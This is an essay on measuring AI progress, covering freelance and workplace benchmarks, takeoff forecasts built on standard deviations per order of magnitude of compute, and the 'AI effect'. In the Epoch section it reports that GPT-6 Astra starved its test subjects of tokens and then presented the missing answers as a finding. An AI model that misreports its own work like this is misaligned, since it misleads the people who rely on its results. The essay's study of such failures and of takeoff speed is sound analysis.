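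When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, or six. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the common reasons for failure, which overlap. About 46% of the failed projects were amateurish in quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt files. In HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index, says that a window design may look very attractive, but nobody will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong.

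By July 2026, the best rate was more than six times as high. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects, with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) has a slightly different figure of 16.1%.)

Some of this rise came from a better set-up. The agents tested at launch could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and had up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. But Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which had the same set-up except for a smaller budget, so the models themselves had probably improved a good deal too.

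The index leaves out some of the hardest parts of a job, such as dealing with clients and work whose results take months to appear. But AI is relatively good at programming, and the index also leaves out back-end programming because the judges couldn't easily assess it on their web platform. So the index may overstate or understate how much remote work AI could do.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. On older models, the AI judge's average matched the human one because its developers had adjusted it to match. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current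 agents are weak at using such software. An automatic score can therefore exaggerate progress on the work that is hard for AI.

### Tasks from a research organisation

Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* introduces an earlier trial in which AI failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho gave it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to more tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

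The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. It had done most of the experiment correctly but still reached a false conclusion.

On 17 November, Epoch AI published a second round with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, although those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

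This uniform failure partly results from how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, models will always fail most of the rest, even as they take over more of the work. The results are good evidence that AI can't yet replace an Epoch AI researcher, but they don't show how much of the researcher's week it could take over.

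In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents succeeded at the work that coding benchmarks measure but failed at the research it was meant to support, although two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate.

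### The tests where AI does well

AI looks much closer to replacing professionals on OpenAI's GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, OpenAI picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's. In 2025, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as equal or better in almost half of cases. At the time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index was completing 2.5% of projects.

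The two results are compatible because the tests involve different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions, so someone else has already decided what needs doing. Many are also the kind of writing and analysis that language models do best. A freelance project can require several kinds of software and a set of files that are consistent with each other.

GDPval scores have since risen a lot, but some of the rise may come from training on similar tasks. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with work by human experts, compares scores on the original public tasks with scores on its own extension of the test.

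| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model does worse on the extension, and Fable 5 goes from last place to first. Harder tasks would lower all the scores, but they wouldn't obviously change the order like this. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are no longer reliable, but that interest wouldn't lead it to favour Fable 5.

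Agents' Last Exam tests longer assignments with several steps. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on this test by 5.2 percentage points at less than a third of the cost. The newer model also gained 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that models are still getting better at office work and much cheaper.

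But the figure for Agents' Last Exam includes partial credit for unfinished work, and full passes can be much rarer. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, passed none of the hardest assignments. AA-Briefcase shows a similar gap. Its 91 tasks require a model to piece together a project from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

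The product rule makes such a gap unsurprising, since a model that meets each of ten independent criteria 65% of the time meets all ten only about 1% of the time. Work that earns partial credit is still useful to an employer who has someone to finish it, but the score gives little indication of whether the employer could do without that person.

### Almost general, within limits

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that it was "almost" AGI. He defines AGI here as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He calls the current state "Jagged AGI" because the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and he notes that it also leaves out most jobs, because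 computer work is only one part of them.

In one of Mollick's examples, Fable 5.2 took a single instruction, worked out how to control an undocumented miniature keyboard and wrote six games for it. In another, it chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote a research paper that he thinks was close to a real contribution. Mollick spent less than an hour on work that he says would have taken a person months.

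The failures were mostly of taste and judgement. Mollick asked for a fun website based on a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and the first version was accurate but joyless. The research paper ran to 182 pages because the model added more analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable 5.2 usually fixed such problems within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out.

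Mollick chose the tasks and judged most of the results himself, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test. It does suggest that some projects now need very little human work. If the paper replaced 400 hours of work and took one hour of his time, his output per hour on that project rose 400-fold. But he says no human had fully checked the results. If a careful check took 40 hours, the gain would fall to about tenfold, and checking could be the bottleneck even though the AI had done nearly all of the research.

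Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the easier a skill is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex work professionals do. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the bar exam, but they think this is very little evidence that it can practise law. They also expect businesses to take a long time to adopt what AI can do. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

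The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index in 2025 supports the argument about measurement. But the Remote Labor Index is also a benchmark, and it covers the kind of work that Narayanan and Kapoor say tests leave out. Its best score rose more than sixfold in under a year, so AI may improve quickly at complex work even if that work is hard to measure.

Their point about adoption could hold even if AI becomes able to do whole jobs. The New York Times' *A.I. Was Supposed to Come for Our Jobs* (2026) reports that the white-collar industries most exposed to AI were still adding jobs in October 2026, though only weakly. That could mean AI can't yet do the jobs or that employers haven't reorganised around it, and we can't tell which from employment figures alone.

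### Whether the gaps are closing as quickly

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 98% in 14 months. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, the best agent could complete only six of the 240 projects at launch. The best score was 15.8% in July 2026 and would have to reach 98% by December to match the pace on FrontierMath. So AI seems to be improving more slowly at whole freelance projects than at the fastest-improving narrow skills, but far faster than chess programs did.

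Two scores aren't enough to predict the rest of the rise. If the best automation rate keeps gaining 13 points every eight months, it will reach 50% in about 21 months and 90% in nearly four years. But scores often follow an S-shaped curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On such a curve, the odds of success grow by a constant factor, and they rose about sevenfold in the eight months between the two scores. At that pace, the automation rate would reach 50% in about seven months and 90% in about 16. Both forecasts are probably too fast, since some of the initial rise came from larger budgets and better software.

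METR's time horizons can't easily fill the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that freelance projects that take people longer are no harder for AI. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it finishes in minutes some coding projects that take people hours. A horizon that doubles every four months therefore doesn't show when AI will be able to do most remote work.

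The most useful new measurement would be how many hours people still spend on each piece of accepted work, including the time they spend instructing the AI, checking its output and fixing mistakes. In the bottleneck formula, halving those hours doubles output, whatever the AI's score on the other tasks. If human hours per project halved every few months across many occupations, the remaining gaps would be closing about as fast as AI's narrow skills are growing. If human hours levelled off at a tenth of the original time while test scores kept rising, the weak-link view would be right about those jobs.

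Researchers would need to keep the same tasks from year to year, including those that AI already does well, and rerun older models whenever they improve the software or raise the budget. They would also have to choose which jobs to follow. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They prefer fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design and AI research itself. Those fields would be a poor sample for predicting when AI will replace most workers, but a better one for predicting takeoff, which could begin while architects and animators still have plenty of work.

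## Using narrow crossings to estimate the speed of takeoff

Takeoff may begin in AI research, once an AI can replace the people who build AI and work on its own successors. Some forecasters have tried to estimate how capable AI would be about a year after that. They look at how far a given increase in resources has moved AI through the human range in exams, programming contests and Go, then assume that AI would keep improving at a similar rate beyond the best humans. This method needs one unit for human skill and another for AI progress.

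### Standard deviations and effective compute

A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If skill follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the average beats 84% of people, two SDs above beats 98%, and three SDs above beats 99.9%. On the same curve, the best person in a profession of two million is about five SDs above the average. Forecasters can use SDs to compare a gain in exam marks with a gain in Go rating.

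Forecasters prefer to measure AI progress in *effective compute* rather than calendar time, because automated research might fit many years of ordinary progress into one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If a developer uses ten times as much computation, and its new algorithms need only a third as much to reach the same performance, effective compute rises 30-fold. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, so this is a rise of about 1.5 OOMs.

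### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, combines the two units in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He starts with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile, or 0.25 SD below the median. GPT-4, without image input, scored at about the 83rd percentile, or 0.95 SD above the median, a gain of 1.2 SD.

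| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 1.2 SD |
| SAT reading and mathematics (college entrance) | 0.5 SD |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 1.0 SD |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SD |
| AP calculus (advanced school exam) | 1.9 SD |

The average gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 1.2 standard deviations (SD). Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more, so AI gained roughly 1 SD per OOM.

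Results from OpenAI's reasoning models seem to support the same estimate. o1 and o3 were each about 1 SD better than their predecessors, o1-preview and o1, at programming contests and at AIME, a school mathematics competition. Each also had roughly ten times as much effective compute for reinforcement learning as its predecessor. But reinforcement learning was only part of their training. If it grew from a tenth of the compute used for the rest of training to an equal amount, total training compute rose by only 0.26 OOM, and a 1 SD gain would correspond to a rate of nearly 4 SD per OOM.

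Go gives a higher figure. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best, which Greenblatt counts as 1.9 SD. The total computation used grew 2.7-fold, or 0.43 OOM, which implies a little over 4 SD per OOM. He suspects this is too high, because comparing two moments in one run can make progress look faster than it is. A later version with a larger network seems to have needed more computation to reach both levels. He also thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead during play.

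Greenblatt's last comparison is with human brains, and it extrapolates from the same weak correlation between brain size and IQ that Grace used in 2015. By his figures, a tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 SD, which would add 6 SD of IQ at 0.3 SD of IQ per SD of brain size. The gain per OOM of computation is half that if a brain ten times larger is like a model that is ten times larger and also trains on ten times as much data, since that takes a hundred times the computation. Greenblatt's range is 2 to 6 SD per OOM. He gives the comparison little weight, partly because age and genes may affect both brain size and intelligence.

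Greenblatt settles on about 1.2 SD per OOM, with "huge error bars". He relies mainly on the language models because he expects automated research to continue their trend, at least at first. His median guess is that AI would gain 6 OOMs of effective compute from better software in the first year after it fully automates AI research. That gives

1.2 SD per OOM × 6 OOMs = 7.2 SD

AI would start that year about 0.5 SD below the best humans in AI research and 1 SD below them in other sciences, so it would finish about 6 SD above them. That is more than the gap between the median and best members of a profession of two million. Greenblatt also assumes that each OOM allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times as fast. By his estimate, the 20,000 copies running at 50 times human speed at the start of the year would become 20 million running at 200 times human speed by the end.

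### The choice of domain

The same 6 OOMs give very different results depending on which domain the forecaster takes the rate from. The last column assumes that effective compute grows steadily through the year and beyond.

| Source of the rate | SD per OOM | Gain from 6 OOMs | Time to gain 7.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs on faster hardware | 0.25–0.5 | 1.5–3 SD | 2.4–4.8 years |
| Exams, rounded | 1 | 6 SD | 14 months |
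| Greenblatt's choice | 1.2 | 7.2 SD | 12 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 | 24 SD | Under 4 months |
| Brain size, top of the range | 6 | 36 SD | Under 3 months |

The chess row, which is not Greenblatt's, converts the 33 to 67 hardware doublings that chess programs would need to cover the human range into 10 to 20 OOMs, assuming that the range is about 5 SD wide. This estimate is very rough because it counts computation during play instead of training, but it shows that evidence from a game can support a slow takeoff as easily as a fast one.

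The larger figures also have no clear meaning. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10¹²⁷ would be 24 SD above the median, so we can't use the curve to infer what such an ability would be like.

Greenblatt considers another scale, on which each OOM improves AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. After 6 OOMs, AI would be as good as the best person from about a million Earths. In a profession of two million, that is only about 2 SD beyond the best human, compared with 6 SD on his preferred scale. He thinks the rank scale may work better near the top of the human range, where AI has advanced more slowly than the SD scale predicts. But he thinks it understates progress beyond that point. For example, he expects that the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

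He calls the estimate more speculative than his usual work. Exam SDs describe everyone who takes the exam, but he applies them to specialists, whose abilities may be spread differently. AI is also likely to be better at some parts of each profession than others. In some fields, being 6 SD better than the best human may not help much. He doubts this applies to AI research, where the best scientists seem to achieve much more than typical ones, but he is extrapolating beyond the range of human ability.

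Greenblatt also describes a method based on skill at AI research instead of exams or games. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its few best researchers, a gap of about 3 SD. If the first year of automated research then brings five years' worth of ordinary progress, AI would cross 2.5 more gaps of that size, or 7.5 SD. If the first crossing takes only one year because AI has already tripled the pace of research, that crossing required three years' worth of ordinary progress, so five years' worth would take AI across 1.7 more gaps, or 5 SD. This crossing is more useful than one in an exam or game because it measures the skill that matters. But nobody can make the estimate until AI has almost caught up with the best researchers, when there may be little time left to use the forecast.

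### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a more detailed model on 30 December 2025. It simulates how AI speeds up AI research and tracks five main milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all of an AI company's coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can do all of its AI software research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's |
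| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

If the best professional is 5 SD above the median, superintelligence is 10 SD above the best. Greenblatt's AI would still be well short of that level after its first year.

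After the Automated Coder, the model's forecast depends heavily on *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less, because companies have limited computing power for experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep speeding up research even when the number of experiments can't grow much.

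The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher 3.1 SD above the median a taste of 3.7. For an AI that is z SDs above the median researcher,

taste = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

Each SD therefore makes the choice of experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. The model assumes that z rises by a fixed amount, the *taste slope*, for each OOM of effective compute. The taste slope plays the same role as Greenblatt's 1.2 SD per OOM.

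Better taste speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. But improvements also get harder to find as software gets better. If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If m is larger than β, b is below 1 and research keeps accelerating until it approaches some limit. The median settings are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last.

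That value of m corresponds to a taste slope of about 1.35 SD per OOM, close to Greenblatt's figure. The table shows the effect of other slopes with the same β, assuming the first doubling of research speed took six months.

| Taste slope (SD per OOM) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (32 times the speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% longer | 8.6 years |
| 1.2 | 35% longer | 5 years |
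| 1.35 (median setting) | 20% longer | 3.7 years |
| 4 (AlphaGo Zero) | 33% shorter | 1.3 years |

The dividing line is about 1.7 SD per OOM, well inside the range of Greenblatt's estimates, so the time to superintelligence is very sensitive to the slope. The full model usually gives a faster takeoff than the table suggests, because it also includes growing computing power and better coding. In 38% of its simulations, taste alone is enough to make each doubling shorter than the last.

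The developers estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. Their new model forecasts a slower takeoff than the model behind *AI 2027*, and they attribute most of this change to the new estimate of how quickly taste improves. In the earlier model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, and only 17% of the new model's simulations are that fast. So evidence from past crossings can favour a slower takeoff even when the people presenting it expect a fast one.

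Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, then used his own judgement to move its forecasts back towards a fast takeoff. With his settings, the model gave a 26% chance of AI going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of it taking under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and manufacturing, and because AI companies could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The median simulation took about five years, but Lifland's own median was about two. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half, although Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on when AI will automate coding.

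Three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. Adding a year and a half to Kokotajlo's new date puts superintelligence around the end of 2029, though medians don't add exactly.

### Measuring research judgement

Researchers have no equivalent of the Elo rating, so forecasters have to infer the taste slope from other skills. The few tests of research taste are recent and small. Baig, Joren and Benton built one called TASTE, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety experiments and predicts which one experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that such researchers would get 77% of the 92 comparisons right. Current models got between 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

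Guessing would give 50%, with a typical error of about 5 points on a test this short, so even Fable 5's score is only modest evidence of taste. The result also can't be turned into a slope without knowing how much researchers differ from one another and how much effective compute each model had. A model that learned to predict researchers' preferences perfectly would also learn their mistakes.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test that ranks published papers by how quickly they gather citations, then checks whether a model can predict which approaches will succeed. This test depends less on a few judges' opinions, but a paper may attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous.

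Exams and board games may be poor substitutes for tests of research taste, because research has no quick, automatic score. Taste also depends on experience in a particular field. Researchers learn which experiments are informative by running them, and some of that knowledge becomes outdated as the field changes. An AI that had learned every textbook could still need new experiments to keep its taste current, so more training computation might not improve taste as steadily as it does in the model.

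Even a good measurement of the slope would not show how much each SD increases the value of experiments. The model's developers assume that every SD multiplies it by the same factor, and a survey with twelve responses suggests that this is about right between the median researcher and the best. At 9 SD above the median, the formula makes experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and no human example can show whether that is realistic. The developers do cap taste, but they had to estimate the cap too.

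### Limits on experiments

Greenblatt's 6 OOMs are as uncertain as his 1.2 SD. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers would have to share it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this with a weighted version of the generalised mean:

speed = (a × Kᵖ + (1 − a) × Lᵖ)^(1/p)

K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both measured relative to today's levels. The share a is set at 0.5. When the exponent p is negative, labour can't fully replace computing power, and even unlimited labour raises the speed of progress to only a^(1/p) times today's. With p = −0.4, the limit is about six times today's speed. Economists' estimates of p run from −1.2 to −0.15, which give limits between 2 and 100 times.

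If better software now brings a fivefold gain (0.7 OOM) each year, a sixfold speed-up would bring 4.2 OOMs in a year. At 1.2 SD per OOM, AI would gain 5 SD instead of 7.2. If the speed-up were limited to twofold, AI would gain only 1.7 SD. The AI Futures Model allows more progress because the limit applies only to how many experiments AI can run, and better research taste multiplies the value of each one. The speed of takeoff may therefore depend on how much an extremely good researcher could learn from a fixed number of experiments.

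Large numbers of AI researchers may also get in each other's way. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarises a July 2026 report which argues that how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results could limit progress. The AI Futures Model partly accounts for this in coding, by treating 100 times as many coders working in parallel as equivalent to only about a tenfold increase in speed.

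### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to some of its 33 settings. One of them, which controls whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier or harder, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he cut the settings to eight and stopped using time horizons. He also stopped treating taste and coding as separate skills. His model has two equations:

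dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour and C is computing power. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along the S-shaped logistic curve σ as effective compute, C × S, grows. f reaches one half when effective compute equals E, and v sets how quickly f rises. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, and β again measures how much harder improvements become.

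The term L / (1 − f) is the bottleneck formula again, so automating 99% of the tasks multiplies human labour by 100. But Kwa's assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.2, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies research output by only about 2.5. METR therefore finds that growth in computing power contributes more to research output than growth in labour.

Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the work. He concludes that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s even if the AI Futures Model is wrong about superhuman taste.

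Kwa's model relies on educated guesses rather than the speed of any past crossing. He guessed that AI could already do 25–50% of AI research in January 2026, and he also guessed how much better it has to get to do more. Under his assumptions, going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, so these guesses are hardly more precise than the estimates of SD per OOM.

Because Kwa leaves out taste, he doesn't forecast takeoff. He presents his results as a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, and says that progress afterwards could be faster if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. He regards early taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires. If so, taste should improve along with coding, much as scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. But Claude Opus 4.8's results on the two research projects were rejected,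 which suggests that taste was still some way behind coding in mid-2026.

Kwa wanted to test his model on earlier data, but AI did very little AI research before 2025, so those data show almost none of the effect he was trying to predict.

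## The AI effect: discounting each crossing once it is achieved

People often stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a tendency called the *AI effect*. Many people saw chess as a test of intelligence until a machine won, and afterwards as a matter of calculation. Anyone who forecasts general AI from past crossings has to decide how much each one counts, and the AI effect can change that judgment. If the effect is a bias, forecasters who share it will underrate how far AI has come. But if people are right to discount the crossings, their speed is poorer evidence about general AI than it seemed.

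### Chess, and two sayings

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were developing one of the first chess programs, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They added, in a qualification that people seldom quote, that someone might discover a trick that is to human thought what the wheel is to the leg, very effective but quite different. A machine built on it might play excellent chess without improving our understanding of the mind, but they saw no such trick in sight.

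In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

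Pamela McCorduck described the general pattern in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, also from 1979. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, many critics said that it wasn't thinking. In the 2004 edition she described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorbed the AI techniques that worked, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they hadn't solved.

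People usually sum this up with one of two sayings. The first, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is Hofstadter's wording of a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and that he was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. The second, that as soon as it works no one calls it AI any more, is credited to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Its exact wording is uncertain because it seems to come from a tribute that the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer published after McCarthy's death in 2011.

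The sayings also differ in that McCarthy's is about the label "AI", while Tesler's is about what people accept as intelligence, which matters more to a forecaster. People no longer call the software that reads addresses on envelopes AI, but that may only mean it has become a familiar product.

McCarthy himself discounted AI's most famous crossing, in chess. In a 1997 review of a book about Deep Blue, he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing. He thought that chess could have taught researchers about intelligence, but that competition had rewarded fast hardware instead.

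### Bias or learning

One explanation of the AI effect is that people change the standard so that machines never meet it, perhaps because they want to keep a special place for humans. The other is that people learn from each crossing that the task didn't require the wider ability they had thought it did.

Bayes' rule helps to separate the two. Suppose a machine with general intelligence would certainly succeed at a task, and let q be the chance that a machine without it would succeed too. When a machine succeeds,

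odds that it is general = odds before / q

Let q be the chance that a machine without general intelligence could do a task, and assume that a machine with general intelligence certainly could. Someone who gives a machine a 5% chance of being generally intelligent should raise that to 51% after it succeeds if they think q is 5%, but only to about 10% if they think q is 50%. A critic who said in advance that only a general intelligence could do the task was claiming that q is close to zero. If the same critic is unmoved when a machine does it, they have implicitly raised q. That is reasonable if they have examined the machine and found that it lacks the wider ability, but it looks like bias if their only reason is that the machine succeeded.

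So we should check whether the person stated the criterion beforehand, including what meeting it would mean, and whether the related abilities arrived with the success.

Chess fits the learning explanation well. Hofstadter had written 17 years earlier that he expected a machine this good at chess to have other abilities too, but Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or even play draughts. He therefore had good reason to conclude that he had been wrong about chess. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described in advance the kind of machine that would prove such an expectation wrong.

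Language is a harder case for the critics. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told to adopt a persona. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The same model could also translate, program and summarise a contract, so anyone who accepted Turing's test in 2015 and dropped it in 2025 has a weaker defence than Hofstadter had.

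But it is hard to know how many people changed their standard after a machine met it. The philosopher John Searle rejected the test in 1980, arguing that a program could produce the right answers without understanding them. Searle's followers are therefore being consistent when they dismiss a machine that passes. Public opinion can seem to shift after every crossing even if no individual changes their standard, because the people who proposed the test go quiet and the people who never believed in it speak up. Showing bias would require the same person's views from before and after the crossing.

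If the learning explanation is right, someone who has wrongly claimed that each of five tasks requires general intelligence should trust their sixth such claim less. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probability from a short record, gives the sixth claim a one in seven chance of being right. The rule treats the six tasks as alike, which they may not be. Still, a forecaster who has learned from chess and Go should expect AI to pass some of the remaining barriers without general intelligence too, perhaps sooner than seems likely.

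### An experiment on what makes people human

Psychologists have tested something close to the bias explanation. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin describe their 2023 studies, published as *The AI Effect*, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They first sorted traits into those people share with AI, such as logic, memory and language, and those that seem distinctively human, such as humour, personality and having beliefs. A survey confirmed that other people agreed. In four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, some people read an article about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. Everyone then rated how essential various traits are to being human.

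People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential, but they did not rate the traits shared with AI, such as logic and language, as less essential. On the simplest account of the AI effect, the shared traits should have lost value once machines had them. Their value declined only relative to the distinctively human traits.

These experiments are good evidence that news about AI can shift people's idea of human nature, at least for a few minutes. They are weak evidence of how people judge AI's progress, because participants did not have to say whether a machine was intelligent or whether an achievement brought general AI closer. Someone could decide that humour is central to being human and also believe that AI will outdo every scientist by 2030. The shift may not be a bias either. If participants took "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart",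 learning that machines can reason is a sensible reason to change their answer. The participants were also members of the public who read the articles in the months before ChatGPT became well known, so the results may not apply to AI researchers or to people who now use such systems every day.

### The first-step fallacy

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI has been moving along a continuum that ends in human-level intelligence, so that every narrow success counts as progress towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this the *first-step fallacy* and credited the idea to the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but climbing can't take it much further and doesn't teach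 it anything about building a rocket.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers in Hanson's survey, took up the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies that lead people to expect general AI too soon. The first is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples include Deep Blue, IBM's Jeopardy program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3, which people had described as steps towards something much broader.

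Five years later, her examples have fared differently. Deep Blue and Watson led to little outside their own tasks. GPT-3's successors, built in much the same way but larger and with more kinds of training, now do well in many fields. So GPT-3 was probably more of a step towards general intelligence than Deep Blue was. Dreyfus's argument shows that progress on one scale needn't be progress on another, but it doesn't give us a way to tell in advance which successes bring general intelligence closer.

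The two checks also work for this mistake. Someone who calls a success a first step should be able to name the second step, and if they are right, related abilities should follow. After GPT-3, related abilities did follow within a few years.

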